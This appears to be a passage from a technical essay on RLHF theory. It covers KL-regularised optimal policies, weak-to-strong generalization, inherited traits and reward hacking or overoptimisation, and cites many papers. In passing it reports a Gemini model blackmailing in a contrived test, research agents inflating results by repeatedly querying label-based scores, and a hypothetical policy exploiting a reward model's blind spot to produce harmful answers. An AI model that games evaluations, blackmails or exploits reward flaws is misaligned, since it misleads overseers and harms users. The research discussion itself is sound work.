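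$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier, and describes the result as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

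$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes three fabricated proofs for every valid one and the reward model gives them all the same score, the best policy writes them in the same ratio.

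Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. Evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well does not change their relative odds, which is the equal-score result again. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can fail. The target distribution may misrepresent what people want, or training may not get close to the target. A longer run or a better algorithm helps only with the second failure, so it cannot restore a distinction missing from the target.

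The reference policy can also outweigh a distinction that the reward does contain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that the optimal policy still prefers the worse of two responses if the reference policy favours it strongly enough. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. If the reference policy favours the worse response by ten to one, the optimal policy still favours it by about 1.35 to one, which is a poor outcome for the user.

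*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the KL penalty prevents the trained policy from ever producing it, whatever its score. This is an extreme case, since language models normally give every sequence of words some tiny probability. In practice, the problem is responses too rare for training to sample.

### What happens to accuracy when the reward measures only warmth

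Suppose a chatbot's answers to some question are either accurate or inaccurate, and either warm or cold in tone. The reward is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cold one, so it does not distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. If $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the probability of each warm answer by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Answer | Reference policy | Reward | Weight after tilting | Trained policy |
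|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, warm | 0.20 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.352 |
| Inaccurate, warm | 0.30 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.528 |
| Accurate, cold | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| Inaccurate, cold | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

The reference policy's warm answers are accurate 40% of the time and its cold answers 80% of the time. Training leaves both rates unchanged but raises the share of warm answers from 50% to 88%, so overall accuracy falls from 60% to about 45%.

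Optimisation can therefore preserve the odds within each equal-reward class and still weaken a missing distinction if that distinction is correlated with something the reward does measure.

Accuracy can also rise in the same way. If we swap the figures for warm and cold answers, so that the warm ones are accurate 80% of the time, the same training raises accuracy from 60% to about 75%. But the reward would have been the same if people had wanted inaccurate answers, and training from the same reference policy would have produced the same trained policy. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the policy recovered the missing distinction from the defective score.

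Best-of-n selection behaves similarly. When it draws four answers from the original reference policy and returns the highest scorer, breaking ties at random, the result is warm about 94% of the time and accurate 42.5% of the time. Among the warm answers it returns, the odds of accuracy are still 2:3. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the data processing inequality to show that the KL divergence of the selected responses from the reference policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For four draws this limit is about 0.64. In the warmth example the divergence is only about 0.46, because there are just two possible scores and ties are broken at random.

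### A weaker penalty does not change the odds

Reducing $\beta$ lowers the share of cold answers, but it does not weaken the reference policy's influence on the odds between responses with equal scores, because $\beta$ does not appear in those odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty does not make a rare good solution more likely relative to a common one.

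Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that pass as $\beta$ approaches zero. In the warmth example, accuracy falls from about 51% at $\beta = 1$ to 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and practically 40% at $\beta = 0.1$, where 40% is the accuracy of the reference policy's warm answers.

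The guarantee no longer holds when $\beta$ is exactly 0. Every policy that gives only warm answers then achieves the maximum reward, whether its answers are accurate or wrong, so the result depends on where training started and which updates the algorithm happened to make. This case matters because some recent work recommends dropping the penalty, as Dymetman notes.

Very small values of $\beta$ also cause a practical problem. The formula describes the best of all possible policies, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman gives a toy example with five responses, three of which pass. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and spreads its answers over the three in almost the same proportions as the reference policy. Another passes 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. If these were the only two policies available, the second would score higher on the objective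 once $\beta$ fell below about 0.06, because the gain of five percentage points in the pass rate would outweigh the larger KL penalty. Real training can therefore lose distinctions that the ideal optimum would have kept.

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, changes the odds by changing the reward. It gives a bonus to high-scoring responses that the reference policy rarely produces, so that the best policy produces all high-scoring responses equally often. If each kind of answer in the warmth example is treated as a single response, accurate warm answers would need a bonus of $0.5\log(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.2$ to become as likely as inaccurate warm ones, which would raise accuracy among warm answers from 40% to 50%. Because the bonus favours rare responses, however, MARA would have reduced the share of accurate warm answers if they had been the more common kind. It can restore variety, but it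 doesn't identify which high-scoring answers people want.

### A floor on error from limited feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* puts a number on the harm done by limited feedback. Suppose that what people want is one of $M$ equally likely targets, and that feedback carries at most $C$ units of information about which one it is. Any learner that has to name the target must then be wrong with a probability of at least

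$$1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result relating information to the chance of error. (The paper's general formula also covers mistakes of differing severity.) Imagine that people might or might not want proofs to be valid, short, warmly worded and fully referenced, which makes 16 possible targets. With one bit of feedback, $C = \log 2$ and the floor is

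$$1 - \frac{\log 2 + \log 2}{4\log 2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A single yes-or-no answer that divides the targets evenly still leaves eight candidates, so the learner is wrong seven times out of eight. The lower bound on the error rate is valid, but the actual rate is higher.

The paper's claim that more labels cannot lower this floor is correct within its own model, where each sample has a newly drawn target and a single feedback signal about it. A million labels may carry a million times as much information as one, but there are also a million targets to identify. A personalised assistant is in roughly this position if it gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each new user, users' wishes are unrelated, and nothing else about a user indicates what they want.

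In ordinary reward modelling, the claim fails because many labels inform the same target. With two independent bits about one target, the floor drops to a quarter, and with three it reaches zero. Four well-chosen questions, one for each property, identify the target exactly. If the answers are noisy, identifying the target takes more of them but is still possible. An annotator who answers a question correctly 75% of the time provides only about 0.19 bits per answer, but a majority vote over about a hundred such answers is almost never wrong if the annotators' errors are independent.

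More labels are useless only when they do not depend on the property in question, as with the evaluators who could not check a proof. If those evaluators can judge the other three properties, unlimited feedback still leaves two equally likely targets, and the learner is wrong half the time. This limit comes from the invariance argument of Skalse and colleagues, not from low channel capacity, which would be a reason to collect more labels. A missing distinction is instead a reason to collect different labels.

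### The premise that fails

The second premise is a theorem, and the conclusion follows if the first premise is true. But the first premise is an assumption about the training pipeline, and standard RLHF does not satisfy it. Training uses the reward and the reference policy together, so the inequality that applies is

$$I(V;\pi) \leq I(V;\,r,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = I(V;r) + I(V;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid r).$$

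The last term is the information about people's values that the reference policy contains and the reward model does not. It is probably more than zero, because a reference policy has learned from a huge quantity of human writing and then from examples of good answers. If nobody cared whether proofs were valid, textbooks would contain more bad ones, and a model trained on those textbooks would write differently. The reference policy can therefore pass the two-worlds test where the reward model fails it, and the trained policy can retain the difference.

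A theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies here. If each of two data sources can separate some rewards that the other cannot, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. But they also observe that most of the sources they studied seem to be ambiguous in similar ways. Human writing might share the annotators' blind spots, because people who cannot spot an invented step in a proof will not remove it from what they publish.

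The argument establishes the weak form of the claim, and an agent that starts from random behaviour and trains only on a learned score nearly meets the condition for it. For a chatbot, the argument supports the narrower claim that, at the optimum, responses with equal reward keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference policy. A policy that already prefers valid proofs may keep preferring them, but the reward will not strengthen that preference among proofs with equal scores.

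Even the narrower statement has exceptions in practice, because developers choose the prompts, read samples and decide when to stop training. If they discard a version of the model because its proofs are fabricated, they are using a judgement about validity that did not come through the reward.

Real networks also share their parameters across prompts, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. Suppose the reward model can tell valid proofs from fabricated ones when they are short but not when they are long. A policy trained on both might learn to check its steps on short proofs and keep doing so on long ones, even though the score doesn't reward it there. This would not violate the data processing inequality, because the reward model contains the information that people want valid proofs and lacks only the ability to apply it to long ones. The policy could just as easily learn to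 bluff on long proofs and then start bluffing on questions that the reward model judges well.

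## Evidence that the policy keeps distinctions the reward lacks

A trained policy may inherit from its reference policy a distinction that its reward model lacks. Researchers have found many inherited distinctions by following models through training, examining their weights, and training strong models on labels from weaker ones. But "keeping" a distinction can mean representing it, using it, or using it because people value it, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

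### Representing, using and valuing a distinction

A policy represents a distinction if its activations differ consistently between the two sides. Researchers often test for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations while leaving the policy unchanged. If a probe can sort valid proofs from fabricated ones, the policy's activations contain this information, but the policy may still write fabricated proofs.

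A policy uses a distinction if its responses depend on that distinction, and this can help or hurt the user. For example, a policy that detects a weak step in a proof might repair the step, or might state it confidently so that nobody checks it.

A policy passes the two-worlds test if training would have produced different behaviour had people wanted something else. Only a policy that passes can be acting on a distinction because people value it. A probe can't show that a policy passes, and neither can a count of valid proofs, since the policy may write them only because its training examples happened to contain them. Researchers can't run the test directly, because they would have to change what people want and train again from the start. But they can change the training data and see what the policy follows.

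### Stances that preference training leaves in place

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced when models acquire the opinions they express. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. By "values" they mean the stances in a model's answers, so the study measures which distinctions a model uses when it answers.

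The base models were Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed their stances early. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, barely raised the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the majority stance in the dataset used, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

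Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy), using comparisons from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, but some of the changes they report are larger than that. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20, and SimPO raised it by 0.27.

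Still, most stances moved little, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style, so the data barely distinguished between stances. To test this, the team generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 in the smaller Llama model and SimPO raised it by 0.15.

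PPO left support unchanged. When the team reversed the labels so that the opposing answer always won, PPO lowered support by only 0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. A strong penalty therefore preserves a stance whether the preference data don't favor either stance or favor the opposing one, and it would also preserve a fault.

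The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The two kinds of model scored very similarly on tests of how often they chose wrongly in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, or cheated on a programming task. The result surprised the team, which warns against extending it to other model families.

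Similar scores before and after reinforcement learning have two possible explanations. The reward may not have depended on these behaviours, or it may have favoured what the fine-tuned models already did. Only the first explanation would mean that the policy kept distinctions the reward lacks.

Neither study shows that a policy acts on a distinction because people value it. The same base model learned to express different views on immigration from WildChat and Alpaca, but those datasets were built to study conversation or teach instruction-following, and neither was chosen for the views on immigration it contained.

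### Behaviour that training bypasses

A distinction can also disappear from a policy's responses but remain in its weights. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms (2024)* examined GPT-2 before and after DPO trained it to avoid toxic language. The model produced less toxic text after training, but the vectors in its weights that promote toxic words had hardly changed. Every set of parameters compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes had combined to steer the model away from activating the toxic vectors, which could still produce toxic text if activated.

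*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity? (2024)* extended the analysis to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and also covered GPT-2 Medium. It found that the popular explanation, that DPO works by dampening a few "toxic neurons", is incomplete. The two explanations differ on where in the network the change happens, which doesn't undermine the finding that the toxic vectors in GPT-2 survived.

This DPO run trained GPT-2 directly against toxicity. If a model can keep the internal basis of a behaviour that training opposes, it can presumably keep a distinction that training ignores. The inference is weaker for long runs of reinforcement learning, which may change a network much more than this run did.

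Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tested how easily a suppressed behaviour returns. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of negative data and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models returning close to their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

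Ji and colleagues' explanation treats a language model as a compressed file of its training data. When the model is trained on a little new data, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would change roughly 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they name as its main limitation.

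A companion experiment trained a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses, and the earlier checkpoint on the later one's. Training the later checkpoint back towards the earlier one gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. Some of this difference may arise only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, since the two directions used different responses for training.

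These results count against the strong form of the claim, because they show that a behaviour missing from a policy's responses may take very little data to bring back. But the new data targeted that behaviour directly, so they supplied information that the earlier training had not. The behaviour that returned was also the unwanted one. Pretraining text contains both safe and unsafe answers, and reversion does not favour the safe ones.

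### Students that outdo their supervisors

The best-known evidence that a model can go beyond its feedback comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They let a small model play the part of the human. It learned a task from correct labels, then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a much larger model trained on those labels alone. They scored the result by the performance gap recovered:

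$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was weakest on the data for ChatGPT's reward model, the case closest to value compression, where students usually recovered only about 10%.

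Burns and colleagues also measured what the student represents separately from how it answers. A linear probe on the original large model, trained with correct labels, was right 72% of the time on average. After the model had trained on the weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers, so the student had learned to represent the correct distinction more clearly than its answers showed.

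The models' pretraining data probably included human writing on many of these tasks, which could make the results too optimistic. A separate experiment on images avoided this problem because the student was pretrained without classification labels. It then learned from a weaker model that was right 56.6% of the time, and reached 64.2% accuracy against a ceiling of 74.9%.

Later work clarifies when weak-to-strong generalization succeeds. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* derives several conditions for a simplified model, including a detectable signal in the pretraining data and an informative supervisor. In this model, performance improves at first, then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* studies students that have the same set of possible solutions as their teachers,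 and relates the gains to how many examples the teacher labels. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even if it did not already know more than the supervisor.

The gains can also shrink or reverse on different data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models. A Qwen student with 8 billion parameters, taught about harmlessness by a supervisor with 1.7 billion, beat the supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset.

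Le and colleagues then penalised students for moving their internal representations away from the pretrained ones. In one case this raised the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Another student stayed 2.61 points below its supervisor despite the penalty. Where the penalty worked, the student seems to have benefited from something that it already represented and that ordinary training on weak labels was damaging.

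In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using small Qwen models. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score that depended on the correct labels. These scores gave them information beyond the weak supervision, and a developer who does not know that a distinction is missing would not have such scores.

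Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, and accuracy rose by half a point, within the noise. The method relies on the large model's own preferences to correct the weak labels, but those preferences were too faint on this data. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge.

### Whether inheritance is luck

A sceptic can accept this evidence and still object that inherited distinctions survive by luck. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so the trained policy keeps inherited bad habits as well as good ones. The reward does not protect the distinction or indicate which side is better.

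Research on Gemini offers some support for this. In a follow-up to its work on fine-tuning, the Google DeepMind team examined three "hereditary traits" that fine-tuned Gemini models have and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The team found that deleting fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly, so developers cannot easily choose what a model inherits.

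Theory also suggests that whether a distinction survives depends on properties of the network that have little to do with what people want. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a small neural network whose reward is a sum of separate features and whose supervisor captures only one of them, the target. They prove that training can sharpen the target and leave the other features intact. For this to happen, the network must devote many more neurons to each of the other features, relative to that feature's weight in the reward, and the training inputs must concentrate on the target. Under standard fine-tuning, the network loses features that resemble the target.

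The weak-to-strong results are partial evidence against the reply that inheritance is pure luck. If it were, students should do worse than their supervisors about as often as they do better, but in the experiments of Burns and colleagues they almost always did better. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Pretraining seems to make the correct distinction easier to learn than another model's errors, at least with limited data.

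This advantage depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues compared sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students did much better than their labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, students did little better than their labels. In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

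Human blind spots are more like the supervisor's reproducible mistakes than like random noise. If annotators consistently approve fluent but fabricated proofs, a model trained on a great deal of human writing may very easily learn what an annotator would approve. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization (2025)* makes the related formal argument that training on biased weak labels does not converge on the right answer in its framework, even with unlimited data.

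A weak label differs from a missing distinction in a more basic way. Labels from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time still favour the correct side, but an evaluator who cannot check proofs is right half the time, so those labels favour neither side. This difference matters for one of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found. Without using any labels, the method searches the student's activations for a direction that separates the answers consistently. The direction doesn't indicate which end is "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the weak labels more often. If the labels were right only half the time, that choice would be random.

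Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that such ambiguity can be unavoidable. In their example, each item has three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A supervisor labels every item $2u + z + v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$. Consider two worlds with opposite correct answers:

| Correct answer | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
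|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student does worse than its supervisor in one world and better in the other, although the items, labels and student are identical. Telling the two worlds apart requires some correct labels, because no amount of unlabelled data is enough. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many directions are uncertain, which can be far fewer than the dimensions of the student's representation. The proof covers only linear students and squared error. *Trust Functions (2026)* takes the same approach in practice, using a small set of correct labels to train a filter that predicts when the weak supervisor is reliable.

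A strong model can be confident even where its weak supervisor gives no guidance. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tested four combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF and another safety dataset. They looked for comparisons in which the weak supervisor was close to 50–50 and the strong model was confidently wrong. Strong models whose confidence varied more tended to have a larger share of errors of this kind. Because the measure covers only the strong model's errors, it doesn't show how often the strong model was confidently right where its supervisor was unsure.

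The best evidence that the policy inherits distinctions the reward lacks by more than chance comes from training without external supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models (2025)* introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels it generates itself. On checking maths answers, judging truthfulness and comparing chatbot responses, the method matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from crowd workers. The researchers also used the method to build a reward model, which they used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

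*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models (2026)* applied the method to moral judgements. It generated labels for 4,000 examples, trained a reward model on them and used that model to label the rest of the data. The final reward model was right 71.3% to 75.4% of the time on a held-out test of social norms, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels.

No human labelled the training examples, but people had written the pretraining text. The model's own labels could therefore draw on information about people's values that a reference policy can hold and a reward model can lack. None of these experiments started from a reward model that had lost a distinction, but they show a source from which a developer could restore a lost distinction, and the strong form of the claim rules out any such source.

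The developer still has to know what to ask for. The moral reward model learned to judge which of two responses was more morally reasonable because researchers chose that question. They knew it had succeeded because they had human labels to test it against. Without those labels, a coherent set of mistaken judgements could have looked just as good.

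## Evidence that optimisation wears away what the reward ignores

A policy that inherits a preference for valid proofs can lose it during training, even if nothing in the reward opposes it. Two responses with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other, but most pairs of responses have different scores.

### Which way an ignored quality moves

Take a single prompt, and let $g(y)$ be a quality that the reward ignores, for example 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. Write $k = 1/\beta$, so that the best policy under the KL penalty is $\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k r(y)}$. Differentiating the average of $g$ under this policy gives

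$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_k}(g, r).$$

A quality the reward ignores rises if responses with more of it tend to score higher, and falls if they tend to score lower. This relationship depends on the current policy, so a quality can rise early in training and fall later.

A negative covariance may be an accident of how the reference policy tends to answer, as when a reward for warmth lowered accuracy because the warm answers happened to be less accurate. It can also come from a limited resource such as length, since using more words for reassurance leaves fewer for checking the facts.

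### Competition for a limited resource

Suppose people's total utility from two qualities, $a$ and $b$, is $\ln a + \ln b$, and the qualities share a fixed budget, $a + b = 10$. The proxy includes only $a$.

| $a$ (the proxy) | $b$ | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving a little of the budget from $b$ to $a$ changes utility at the rate $1/a - 1/b$, so utility rises while $a$ is smaller than $b$ and falls once $a$ is larger. The last step in the table raises the proxy by less than 1% but lowers utility by about 2.3 units.

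*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility increases with every one of them. The proxy increases with some of them and does not depend on the rest. A cost function also increases with every attribute, and only states below a cost limit are feasible.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts.

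A low value may be tolerable, so their main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit:

- For every utility level $u$, the set of states that meet the cost limit and are worth at least $u$ must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. Diminishing returns can ensure this, if the benefit of a further increase in each attribute, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero.
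- At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or which algorithm is used. The logarithmic example meets both conditions if we treat $\ln a$ and $\ln b$ as the attributes, since $\ln b$ can fall without limit.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If $b$ could not fall below 1, optimisation would stop at $a = 9$ with a utility of 2.20. That is a loss for people who started with 5 of each, but a gain for those who started with 2 of each and left the rest of the budget unused. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that the theorem describes what would happen if the floor were low enough, which it might not be. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function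 with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in those cases too.

Both objections apply to chatbots, since there is a limit to how bad a single proof can be. Neth's alternative is that if none of the best feasible states has every missing attribute at its minimum, fully optimising the proxy must lead to a state worse than those. This argument needs much weaker assumptions, but it shows only that the final state is not the best feasible one. That state could still be better than the starting point.

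In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unmeasured quality, and typically puts in less.

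For example, suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally important qualities, each improving with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation measures only one and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, when an even split would be best. Total value is only about 5% below the maximum, because the agent still partly pursues the true objective.

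Wang and Huang's result compares the agent with an ideal agent that has the same budget, so it does not directly show decline over time. If training also tripled the effort available to the model, the neglected quality would get more effort than it had under an even split of the old budget. Wang and Huang expect neglect to worsen as agents use more tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred tools in 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the interactions that can go wrong.

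### Why leaving terms out is rarely safe

A proxy can be unsafe even without scarcity. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner.

If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less. If it also leaves out the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though it is worth half as much. In this setting, an omission is safe when the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

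Even this case stops being safe if the robot can act randomly. Suppose one robot cleans the attic at random one day in ten and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the first robot averages 0.1 on it and the second averages 0, but the second is worth ten times as much to the owner.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A language model samples its responses, so its policy is random in this sense. Any reward model that misses a distinction is therefore hackable, unless it gives every response the same score.

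A proxy reward counts as hackable if it ranks any two available policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even though a training run may never move from the better policy to the worse. The researchers acknowledge that this definition is conservative, and they show that safe, non-trivial proxies always exist when the set of available policies is finite.

Including every attribute would not make a proxy safe either, because badly misweighting an attribute can do as much damage as omitting it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with everything people value but trade the attributes off at different rates. They prove that if no attribute of a feasible state can rise without another falling, some such proxy is highest at that state. In the logarithmic example, the proxy $99\ln a + \ln b$ includes both attributes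 but is highest at $a = 9.9$, where total utility is about 0.

These results concern the limit of unlimited optimisation, which for a language model means a KL penalty approaching zero. They establish only that catastrophic proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues say that their work does not indicate how likely training is to produce one.

### Accurate reward models with bad optimal policies

A reward model can capture a distinction in almost all responses and still miss it in one rare kind. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their conference paper, call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low average error on its data but its optimal policy does badly. Regret is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

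In one paper's example, a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model has learned to score refusals above harmful answers, but the training data contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If such answers make up one in 100,000 of the data, the reward model could overrate them by the full range of the reward, and its average error would rise by only 0.00001 of that range. A policy that fully optimised this reward would give those answers every time.

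Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error always rules this out if the data give every possible action some probability. But the error must shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest action, and language has an enormous number of rare responses.

For a fixed error tolerance $\varepsilon$, there may be no safe data distribution. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles of answer with no responses in common. Whatever data the developers collect, at least one style must make up 1% of it or less, and the reward model can be completely wrong about that style without exceeding the tolerance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy does not remove the problem, although the harmful behaviour must then be even rarer in the data for the problem to arise.

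This is a worst-case analysis, and Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better. The analysis does not estimate how often reward models make such errors, but it means that a good average score on test data can't rule them out.

### Overoptimisation in language models

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard way to measure overoptimisation. They replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could track the true reward throughout training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declines. While the square-root pattern holds, doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. Wang and colleagues report that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also degrade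 at higher divergences.

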